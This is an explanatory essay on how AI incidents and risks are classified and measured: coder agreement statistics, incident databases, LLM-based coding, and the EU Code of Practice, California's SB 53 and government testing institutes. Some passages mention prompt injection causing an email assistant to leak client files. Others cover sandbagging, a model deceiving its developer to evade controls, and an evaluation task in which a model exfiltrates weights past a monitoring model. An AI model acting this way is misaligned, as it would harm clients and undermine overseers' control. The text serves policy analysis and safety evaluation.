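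The accounting firm would be wrong to use the list to decide what to fix first in its email assistant, because the panel rated harm to the whole world. The firm can do little about dangerous capabilities or power centralisation. Overreliance ranked 20th, but the firm could reduce it this week by correcting the accountant's approval screen.

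## Do the classifications work when people apply them?

Experts who rated the 24 MIT subdomains sometimes disagreed about which one a given harm belonged to. If coders disagree in the same way about real incidents, the totals for each subdomain can't be trusted. A taxonomy can be tested on whether coders agree, whether its categories cover real cases, and whether knowing a case's category helps people decide what to do. Agreement is the easiest of the three to measure.

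### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two people read 100 incident reports and mark each harm as intentional or unintentional. They choose the same answer for 80 reports. That sounds good, but if each of them had tossed a coin every time, they would still have matched on about 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

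When nearly every case belongs in one category, kappa can be low even though coders rarely disagree. On the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, 958 of 988 incidents (97%) happened after deployment. Two coders who each picked "after deployment" at random 97% of the time would agree on about 94% of incidents. If real coders agreed on 95%, their kappa would be only 0.14.

### The AI Incident Database

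The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects public reports, mostly from the news, and groups those about the same event. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incidents from May to July 2026, the last of them numbered 1618. The database hosts several taxonomies because its founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

| Scheme | What coders record | Incidents coded |
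|---|---|---|
| CSET's harm taxonomy | Whether harm was tangible or intangible, and whether it happened, nearly happened or might happen | 214 by 2024 |
| Goals, methods and failure causes (GMF) | What the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically | 188 by 2024 |
| MIT's taxonomies | Cause and subject | 988, by language model |

One of the accounting firm's clients was fined after the firm's email assistant answered him vaguely. Under CSET's taxonomy, the fine is a tangible harm and the unequal treatment is an intangible one. Under GMF, the goal is answering email, the method is a language model, and the failure might be biased training data.

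An outsider can rarely be sure of that last label. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) therefore ask coders to mark each label as "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were potential. Coders nearly always know a system's goal, so the share of potential labels must have been higher for methods and causes. The weakness is more in the evidence than in the scheme, which at least shows readers where the coders were guessing.

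*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the CSET team repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures. This reduced disagreement between annotators but didn't remove it, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience. Intangible harms were especially hard to annotate. An annotator can confirm that a car hit someone, but may not be able to tell whether a stereotype in search results harmed anybody.

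Other difficulties come from the events themselves. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty part of the system came into use, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. Editors could count the scandal as one incident or as one for each family. Sometimes a coder would need to know whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, but nobody may ever find that out, however well coders are trained.

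### Coding by language model

Human coders are slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to classify incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presented a proof-of-concept tool that applied MIT's taxonomies and a severity scale to AIID's reports. The tool became the MIT AI Incident Tracker, whose developers now claim on its *Harm Taxonomy* page that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other.

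They promise an article with the evidence, but in early November 2026 the page still described it as forthcoming, and it appears not to have been published. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?*, the team had not completed a systematic validation study by May. The closest substitute is the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which compares eight language models with labels that human raters had agreed on. For ordered scales such as severity, the team used a weighted kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3.

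Even if the claim is true, the classifier may be less accurate than a single expert. Suppose two experts each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If the consensus is always right, a classifier that matches it 68% of the time agrees with it as often as the experts agree with each other. But the classifier is wrong 32% of the time, compared with 20% for each expert.

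*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports how well raters agreed on two narrow topics. On injuries involving autonomous vehicles, the average kappa was 0.56 between pairs of people and 0.69 between a person and the model. On chatbots, the figures were 0.68 and 0.81. People therefore often disagreed with each other even about a narrow question. The researchers call the comparison a sanity check, since they had at most six pairs of people and four pairs of a person and the model per topic. They also distrust one perfect score, because a rater may have seen the other's labels.

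Models do much worse on some facets than on others. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped news reports into 54,386 incidents. A language model suggested labels for 2,285 of them, and two experts then reviewed each of these independently, agreeing with a kappa of 0.74. Both experts started from the same suggestions, so they would probably have agreed less without them.

The model that the team chose to label the whole collection identified intent correctly for 78% of test incidents, but the AI Act's four risk levels for only 54%. At that rate, about 25,000 of the 54,386 incidents have the wrong risk level. The model was right about timing for 94%, but answering "after deployment" every time would have scored almost as high. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the labels to study large groups of incidents rather than to judge individual cases. Even for large groups, errors cancel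 out only if the model is as likely to rate an incident too high as too low.

### Twenty out of twenty

Small tests can produce high agreement scores. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures of AI systems into six classes, including infrastructure, integration, and safety and compliance. Bajaj labelled 50 incidents, 14 of them composites of anonymised company failures. A second engineer then labelled 20 of the incidents without seeing Bajaj's labels, and the two agreed on all 20. The agreement expected by chance was 21%, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was 1.00. Bajaj calls this strong evidence that experts can apply the classes consistently.

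Twenty cases are too few to establish that. Two coders who agreed on 86% of such incidents in the long run, with a kappa of about 0.82, would still agree on all 20 about one time in 20. The second engineer also found four of the cases ambiguous. If the engineer had classified those four differently, agreement would have been 80% and kappa about 0.75.

The choice of cases and coders matters too. The sample covered five of the six classes, because Bajaj had found no real incident for the sixth. In at least one borderline case, the incident description included the cause that both coders then chose. Bajaj discloses that the second engineer had written a paper cited in the study. Two people who already think about failures in similar ways may agree more than an engineer and a lawyer would. A more convincing test would use several hundred real incidents and coders from different professions who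 had no part in designing the scheme.

### Cases without a category

A scheme's coverage depends on its purpose. GMF records technical failures, but AIID also includes deepfakes, in which the software may work exactly as a fraudster intends. Coders can leave such incidents out, as long as nobody treats the GMF totals as totals for all of AIID. MIT's severity scale rates single incidents, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

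*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 types of weakness or mark them as out of scope. The out-of-scope option covers cases such as a biased hiring tool, which can do real harm without being a vulnerability in a language model. But 6,297 of the incidents came from security databases and only 342 from a collection of news about AI harms, so a coverage figure for the whole set would mainly measure how well a security list fits security records. The researchers also treat agreement among the three models as a sign of confidence, although the models may make the same mistakes.

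Gaps in a classification are harder to notice when coders have to choose a category for everything. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) sorted the same set of risks with two schemes. The DeepMind scheme by Weidinger and colleagues has no category for faults in the model itself, and over 62% of the risks went under "representation and toxicity". With MIT's taxonomy, which has one, 44% went under discrimination and toxicity and 37% under AI system safety. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that AI developers worry about little except offensive or biased output.

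### What developers, researchers and journalists notice

Rao and colleagues had taken those risks from model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models on Hugging Face. Of the 461,181 cards in July 2024, only 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks. About 85% of these sections had no substantive content, usually because the developer had not filled in the standard template. The rest contained 37,401 mentions of risks, which the team reduced to a catalogue of 2,863 by removing duplicates.

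GPT-4o, a language model, extracted and classified the risks. It matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 50 risks, and for 83% of the entries in MIT's repository. The team found many of the mismatches defensible because the risks fitted more than one category.

The team then compared the developers' risks with 967 risks from MIT's repository and 869 incidents from AIID. These five categories differed in telling ways:

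| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical limits, such as a model being unable to handle long texts. These two categories also account for about half of the reported incidents, so the developers' concerns were reasonable. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook fraud and manipulation, which depend on how people behave. That seems right for developers, but the evidence is weaker for researchers, because the gap between 17% and 22% is small and the two figures measure different things.

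The developers' column also needs careful reading, because it counts all 37,401 mentions, including sections copied from one card to another. Rao and colleagues kept the copies because the same risk can also appear several times in the other two sources. But two researchers who each write about a danger have presumably both considered it, while a developer who copies another model's warnings may not have.

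News reports aren't a neutral standard either. Daniel Atherton, an editor of AIID, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of those to the database. Suppose 100 deepfake scams and 5,000 wrong answers about tax happen in a year. If the press reports one scam in ten and one wrong answer in a thousand, the database will contain ten scams and five wrong answers, so scams will look twice as common as wrong answers when they are actually 50 times rarer. Rao and colleagues accept that the press is less likely to report slow harms, such as growing inequality, and regard researchers' attention to these harms as forward-looking.

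The choice of news sources also affects the results. Fraud is the second most common subdomain in AIID, with about 20% of incidents, while cyberattacks and weapons account for less than 9%. In RiskNet, which takes about two-thirds of its reports from a collection of Chinese news, cyberattacks and weapons account for 18% and fraud for 12%. Some of this difference may come from the classifiers, since RiskNet's classifier can assign several subdomains to one incident and often picks the wrong ones.

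Trends are also hard to interpret. Malicious use accounted for 22% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues classified, but 38% (567 of 1,498) in the later data used by *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). The increase may reflect more criminal use of AI, more interest in deepfakes among journalists, or the different classifiers used for the two datasets.

### What counts as an incident?

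Before anyone can classify an incident, someone has to decide that it is one. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main definitions:

| Definition | Must harm have happened? | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AIID, "incident" | No, near harm also counts | None |
| AIAAIC, another public collection, "incident" | No, potential harm also counts | None |
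| OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, "incident" | Yes | None |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Yes | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Not always | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

If a monitor stops the email assistant before it uses the partner's stolen password, AIID could record the near-miss as a near harm. The OECD would call it a hazard, its term for an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The firm would not have to report it under the AI Act. SB 53 does cover one kind of event without harm, in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk, but the near-miss at the accounting firm wouldn't qualify.

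Researchers who combine databases also need a rule for when two reports describe the same incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pools AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into 1,901 incidents. When in doubt, the researchers keep records apart, because wrongly merging two incidents removes one from the data, while missing a match only leaves a duplicate. Zhang and colleagues first joined reports in chains, so that if A matched B and B matched C, all three became one incident. This put more than 260,000 reports into a single incident, so they then required every report in a group to match every other. In a test with 351 known incidents, the stricter rule produced 476 groups, 36% too many.

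### One standard or several?

Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting definitions cause problems because a definition determines what a company must report. A developer that operates in Europe and California, for example, has to check each event against two definitions. They say that having several taxonomies may be useful, however, because different taxonomies answer different questions, such as why an incident happened and what harm it caused, and one database can hold both answers.

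Supporters of a common standard can point out that nobody can add up incidents across companies or countries if each uses its own categories. Decisions that governments must make together are even harder. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no working criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination. They propose a shared framework for that decision but would let each country choose its own response.

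A single set of categories would also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy of technical methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the taxonomy would solve that problem but make new totals hard to compare with old ones.

Their distinction between definitions and taxonomies is helpful, but it does not hold where a category has legal consequences. Under the AI Act, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. A company that chooses the wrong category could miss the deadline. These categories are useful because they change what somebody must do. For the same reason, everyone subject to the law needs to use the same categories, whereas researchers looking for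 patterns in old incidents do not.

The two sides could agree on the facts to record. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) put common data fields on the agenda at NIST's workshop in May 2026. Rao and colleagues also want every description of a risk to include the situation in which harm might occur. With such facts, people can apply a new taxonomy to old cases. For example, people can later count the payroll leak as a prompt injection if the accounting firm keeps the invoice and the assistant's log, but not if it records only "privacy breach".

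## Why do governments and academic bodies treat this as a scientific problem?

Developers of the most advanced models now have legal duties that depend on how they classify a risk, so a disagreement between the people classifying it can become a disagreement with a regulator. Governments therefore have a practical reason to fund research on classification and measurement. They also want evidence that doesn't come only from developers, and they need to combine results from many countries because no single institute can test everything.

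### Europe's four specified risks

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that offers one way to comply. CSET describes the Code as voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements another way. The chairs who led the drafting expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

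Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever its model is for. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

To find other systemic risks, a company follows a procedure:

1. It lists risks that its model could pose. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the headings as public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. The company must take account of incidents and near-misses with similar models, and of relevant information from the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models.
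2. It examines the nature and sources of each risk. The sources include the model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to state falsehoods) and its affordances (such as access to tools).
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic, and writes scenarios for those and for the four specified risks.

In the hypothetical crash, cash-management agents from a dozen vendors all sold at once. The damage would fall under the well-being of society, and the agents' permission to move money would be an affordance. But the Act limits systemic risk to risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, and none of the agents needed to be advanced to cause the crash. A provider could conclude in good faith that the Code didn't cover it, although most economists would call it systemic.

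Once a company has identified a risk, it must model it with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", though the Code doesn't name any. The company must also estimate the risk's probability and severity, but it can use either a word such as "moderate" or a range of percentages and euros. One company could simulate thousands of attacks, as Murray and colleagues did, while another rated the same risk "unlikely" and "high impact" on a chart. It isn't clear that the second company would be in breach.

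The drafters had a reason to leave the method open, since a method written into the text in 2025 might already be out of date. The Code's recitals describe finding the most effective methods as "an evolving challenge". They also allow a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule a risk out. But the state of the art is hard to identify while researchers are still publishing lists of unsolved problems, such as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The AI Office has to judge each company's choice of method, and it needs scientists to do that. The chairs wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that nobody there had the job of following the most advanced research.

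The Code also makes companies divide each of the four specified risks into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must define these tiers by capability and may add estimates of risk. This makes the tiers easier to test, but it encourages companies to treat a capability as the risk itself. Even a capability score is uncertain. A model that solves 30 of 50 test tasks scores 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 74%. If a tier starts at 70%, the test can't show whether the model has reached it. The Code therefore requires a safety margin, but lets companies choose its size.

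### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of these:

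- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

In the first example of expected harm, a leak of all the accounting firm's client files cost it $3.5 million. If one hidden instruction worked on the same email assistant at 500 such firms, the total would be $1.75 billion, well over the threshold. Lawyers would still have to argue about whether leaked files are lost property, whether 500 leaks are one incident, and whether the model acted without human oversight when a stranger had told it what to do. Because the law sets an exact figure for damage but not for probability, they could also argue about whether the risk was "material" before the leaks.

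New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed it with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and later amendments brought its definitions close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

Three large developers had published their own categories before any of these rules applied. The table uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, February 2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025). Developers revise these documents often. OpenAI distinguishes "tracked" categories, which have thresholds that trigger safeguards, from "research" categories, which it is still studying.

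| Danger | EU Code | SB 53 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Specified | Yes | Tracked | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Specified | Only without meaningful human oversight | Tracked | No formal threshold | Yes |
| Loss of control | Specified | If a model evades its developer or user | Research | Sabotage by a model | Misalignment |
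| Harmful manipulation | Specified | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI that automates AI research | Not a specified risk | No | Tracked | Yes | Yes |

Only the first row has a full category in every column. Categories with the same name may still cover different events. If a criminal uses a model to write malware and directs each step of the attack, this counts as cyber offence in Europe but probably isn't covered by California's SB 53, because a person supervised the model. In the last row, the lists differ in approach. Developers worry that a model able to do AI research could advance AI faster than anyone can build safeguards, whereas SB 53 lists harmful events, and faster research alone is not one.

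The similarity between the lists is weaker evidence that these are the gravest dangers than it seems. The chairs say they revised the Code over several rounds with feedback from AI companies, civil society and independent experts, so they knew the companies' categories well.

### Evidence that developers don't control

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives several reasons for a public body to test AI. Developers did their own safety research, but to no common standard. Most tests of the leading systems took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders couldn't verify the results. A public institute would be free from commercial pressure and could run tests that require secret knowledge about national security. The minister responsible, Michelle Donelan, wanted the institute's work to move the discussion from the speculative towards the "scientific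 and empirical".

This body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. It is not a regulator, and its founding paper ruled out declaring any system "safe".

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Dual-use science means research that could help make weapons as well as medicines. The institute chooses its areas by how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether it threatens national security, how much the most advanced AI adds to the risk, and whether a government body is best placed to work on solutions.

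AISI also studies how AI systems are tested. It describes testing as an immature science, with little agreement on methods or terms and haphazard data analysis. Its work on autonomous systems combines classification with testing. Researchers first use fault trees and STPA to map how people could lose control of an AI system. They then divide each dangerous ability into smaller ones that they can test. One set of 50 tasks covers the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one task, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing.

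Even a well-funded tester would miss some problems. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, or do something harmful so rarely that the tester never sees it. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, a tester who makes 300 runs has about a 3% chance of seeing it, but a million runs by customers would produce about 100 cases.

AISI has tested whether models help with crime by sending them many requests, such as asking how to embezzle from an employer without being caught. It used a language model to grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or refusal. AISI acknowledges that this measures whether a model complies, but not whether a criminal gains anything he couldn't find online. It therefore plans to compare people who have AI with people who have only internet search.

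The US equivalent is CAISSI, a part of NIST that was called CAISI until autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its remit. The center leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors in foreign adversaries' AI systems, compares American and foreign systems, and helps companies write voluntary standards.

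The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards. Specialists from other agencies help through a taskforce called TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and the National Institutes of Health among its members.

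The centre also has a measurement programme, which NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* describes. Its researchers examine whether one language model can reliably grade another, whether benchmarks are statistically valid, and how to express the uncertainty in a result. The same problems make it hard to trust automated incident coding or to place a model in one of the Code's tiers.

In November 2024, the UK government announced a second, more specialised body, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), with £8.22 million of initial funding. Through LASR, intelligence and defence agencies work with universities to study how AI affects national security, especially in cyberspace. AISI works with LASR to identify how AI could help attackers.

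These institutes are only partly independent of developers. Companies give them access voluntarily, so a developer that disliked one set of findings could refuse the next test. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government, and its remit includes opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. By contrast, signatories to the EU Code must normally give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. A company need not give this access if it shows that its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules.

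### Pooling the evidence

In 2023, countries at the first AI Safety Summit agreed to produce a shared scientific report on advanced AI. They wanted a summary of existing research rather than new experiments, partly because they disagreed about how serious the risks were. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026.

The process resembles that of the UN's climate panel, but governments have less control over it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. Independent experts write it, and representatives of the countries that attended the summit form an advisory panel. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a secretariat inside AISI supports them. Reviewers from industry and civil society, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND and the Indian trade association NASSCOM, comment on drafts.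 In *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026), the trade association techUK says the report involved more than 100 experts and has 1,451 references in about 200 pages.

The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that the report is editorially independent and doesn't recommend specific policies. This makes it easier for governments with different policies to accept the same evidence. The report does favour some general practices, such as using several layers of protection and combining threat modelling, capability tests and incident reports.

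The report synthesises existing research, so it may cover one danger in more detail than another simply because more teams study it. Researchers can reduce this problem by agreeing on what to study next. At a conference in Singapore in April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries drew up the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It divides research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once people are using them. The Singapore Consensus seeks subjects on which even rivals have a reason to cooperate, much as competing aircraft makers share information about safety.

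The United Nations created a wider body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals rather than for their governments. The panel is to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects every year and, like the safety report, is not supposed to prescribe policy. Its membership should make it easier for countries that did not attend the 2023 summit to trust the results. But the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

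In September 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published its own assessment, *Frontier AI Risks*. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* lists its five priority threats:

- cyberattacks
- democratic instability
- AI misalignment
- loss of meaningful human control
- chemical and biological misuse

The Turing researchers see broad agreement that an AI catastrophe is a realistic possibility in the short to medium term. They call for binding rules, which the international report does not, and give scientists specific problems to work on. For example, they consider the AI "kill switch" that people often mention a metaphor rather than proven engineering. Scientists still have to find out whether a widely used system can be shut down safely, and what evidence would prove it. The researchers also want to verify whole systems,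 including the people and procedures around a model. This would cover failures like the one involving the accountant's approval screen, which no test of the model alone could reveal.

These bodies agree on a good deal, but they share people and evidence. Bengio chairs the international report, sits on AISI's advisory board, helped to write the Singapore Consensus and was one of the chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter. AISI hosts the report's secretariat and supplies some of its evidence. Shared members help the institutions to use the same terms and learn from one another, but they also mean that four documents naming the same danger may reflect only one or two independent judgements.

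### What the priorities leave out

Critics object that official bodies concentrate on security and neglect fairness, work and concentrated power. The official lists support this objection. Unfair discrimination, inequality and concentrated power are not among the EU Code's four specified risks or the Turing Institute's five threats, although many documents in the MIT repository mention these risks and the expert panel of Saeri and colleagues put power centralisation among its five most severe.

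Britain's priorities have narrowed. The institute's 2023 founding paper set out plans to test for biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that the change removed bias from the government institute's work altogether. The international report has narrowed too. Trowers & Hamlins describe its new focus as "emerging risks", and the 2026 edition has no separate sections on bias, privacy or market concentration, which the first edition covered.

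The preference for security comes partly from how institutes gather evidence. Before a model is released, a tester can ask it for help with a nerve agent. Unfair treatment of job applicants depends on which employer uses the model and how, so much of the evidence appears only after release. No test of a single model could show that a few companies control too much of the economy. An institute that looks for "demonstrable" risks will therefore tend to find those that can be tested in a laboratory. It will then measure those risks better, which makes them easier to write into law, and the law creates demand for more of the same measurements.

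AISI can answer that no institute should do everything, and that a government body with access to secrets should do the work that others can't. This is reasonable if somebody else does the rest. In Europe, other parts of the AI Act cover discriminatory uses such as unfair recruitment tools, and the Code's procedure for identifying further risks includes risks to fundamental rights. But a company must always assess the four specified risks, while it has to model these further risks only after identifying them.

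AISI also began work on societal resilience in 2025. It plans to monitor overreliance on AI, threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market, and instability in markets where many AI agents interact, which caused the invented crash. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* argues that the greatest risks of a new technology usually come from how people adopt it, and acknowledges that reliable data on AI use are lacking. The institute has paid outside researchers to fill some of the gaps. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* describes an £8.5 million fund for studying risks in sectors such as healthcare, energy and finance, with grants of up to £200,000. The fund equals about 13% of AISI's annual budget, but is only part of what AISI spends on such questions.

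In the US, NIST's programme also still covers bias. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST's consortium of outside organisations dropped "safety" from its name, but that one of its six new groups studies the bias and limitations of generative tools and another studies risks and impacts.

The institutions have a weaker answer to the risk of concentrated power. Donelan's foreword to the 2023 paper warned that AI could put unaccountable power "into the hands of a few", but this risk isn't one of the six areas in AISI's agenda. Governments may be poor judges of the danger because they could be among those who gain the power. CAISI, for instance, is meant to help ensure American dominance of international standards. Universities and international bodies are better placed to study the risk, but they depend on companies and governments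 for much of the data.

### Findings that outsiders can't check

Scientists normally publish their methods so that others can repeat the work. AISI says it can't publish all of its methods or aims, and its public agenda leaves out the details of its research on dual-use science. CAISI's agreements with developers allow tests in classified environments. Full publication could be dangerous, since a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen might help others do the same.

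But secrecy also hides ordinary mistakes. If an institute announces that a model gives "significant" help with biological weapons but keeps the tasks, grading and comparison group secret, outsiders can't tell whether novices succeeded twice as often with the model or the model only answered textbook questions. A government could also make the same announcement to delay a foreign rival's product.

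The institutes reply that they publish what they can. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems, and the institute gives away software, such as its Inspect tool, so that others can run their own tests. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents the report as a way to increase openness and trust. A summary of trends is useful to the public, but another scientist can't use it to check a particular result. For the most sensitive work, a second institute with the right clearances could repeat the tests and publish only whether it reached the same conclusion. In less sensitive areas, there is little reason to delay publication. The EU Code normally lets a company delay an outside evaluator's publication for no more than 30 business days.

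### Three names in three years

The US institute began as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and is now CAISSI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first change as a break with the past, complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the institute's main role stayed largely the same. The second change made even less difference to the written remit, which matches the 2025 version in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* almost word for word, with "AI" replaced by "SI".

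Testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks has survived a change of president and two changes of name, which is the institutions' best answer to the worry that priorities change with governments. The testing's independence from politics is less certain. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information, a news website, that the administration plans to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House. A White House official said coordination problems had made it necessary to bring the centre's leadership closer to decisions on AI. The move might help scientists be heard, but it would also make it easier for politicians to influence which results the scientists report.

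New terms make it harder to compare evidence over time. Researchers who search US documents for "AI incident" may now miss a "control incident" recorded under "SI" (super intelligence). They may also misread what they find, because scientists already use "super intelligence" for AI that surpasses people at every mental task, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes guidance to the US Marine Corps explaining that SI covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI and that the rules on security and privacy don't change with the name.

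The two definitions may not stay the same. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reports that the order behind the new terms gave officials 60 days to develop a possible new federal definition. If they restrict it to the most capable systems, the accounting firm's email assistant could count as SI in an October 2026 report but not in a 2027 one, even if the assistant itself hasn't changed.
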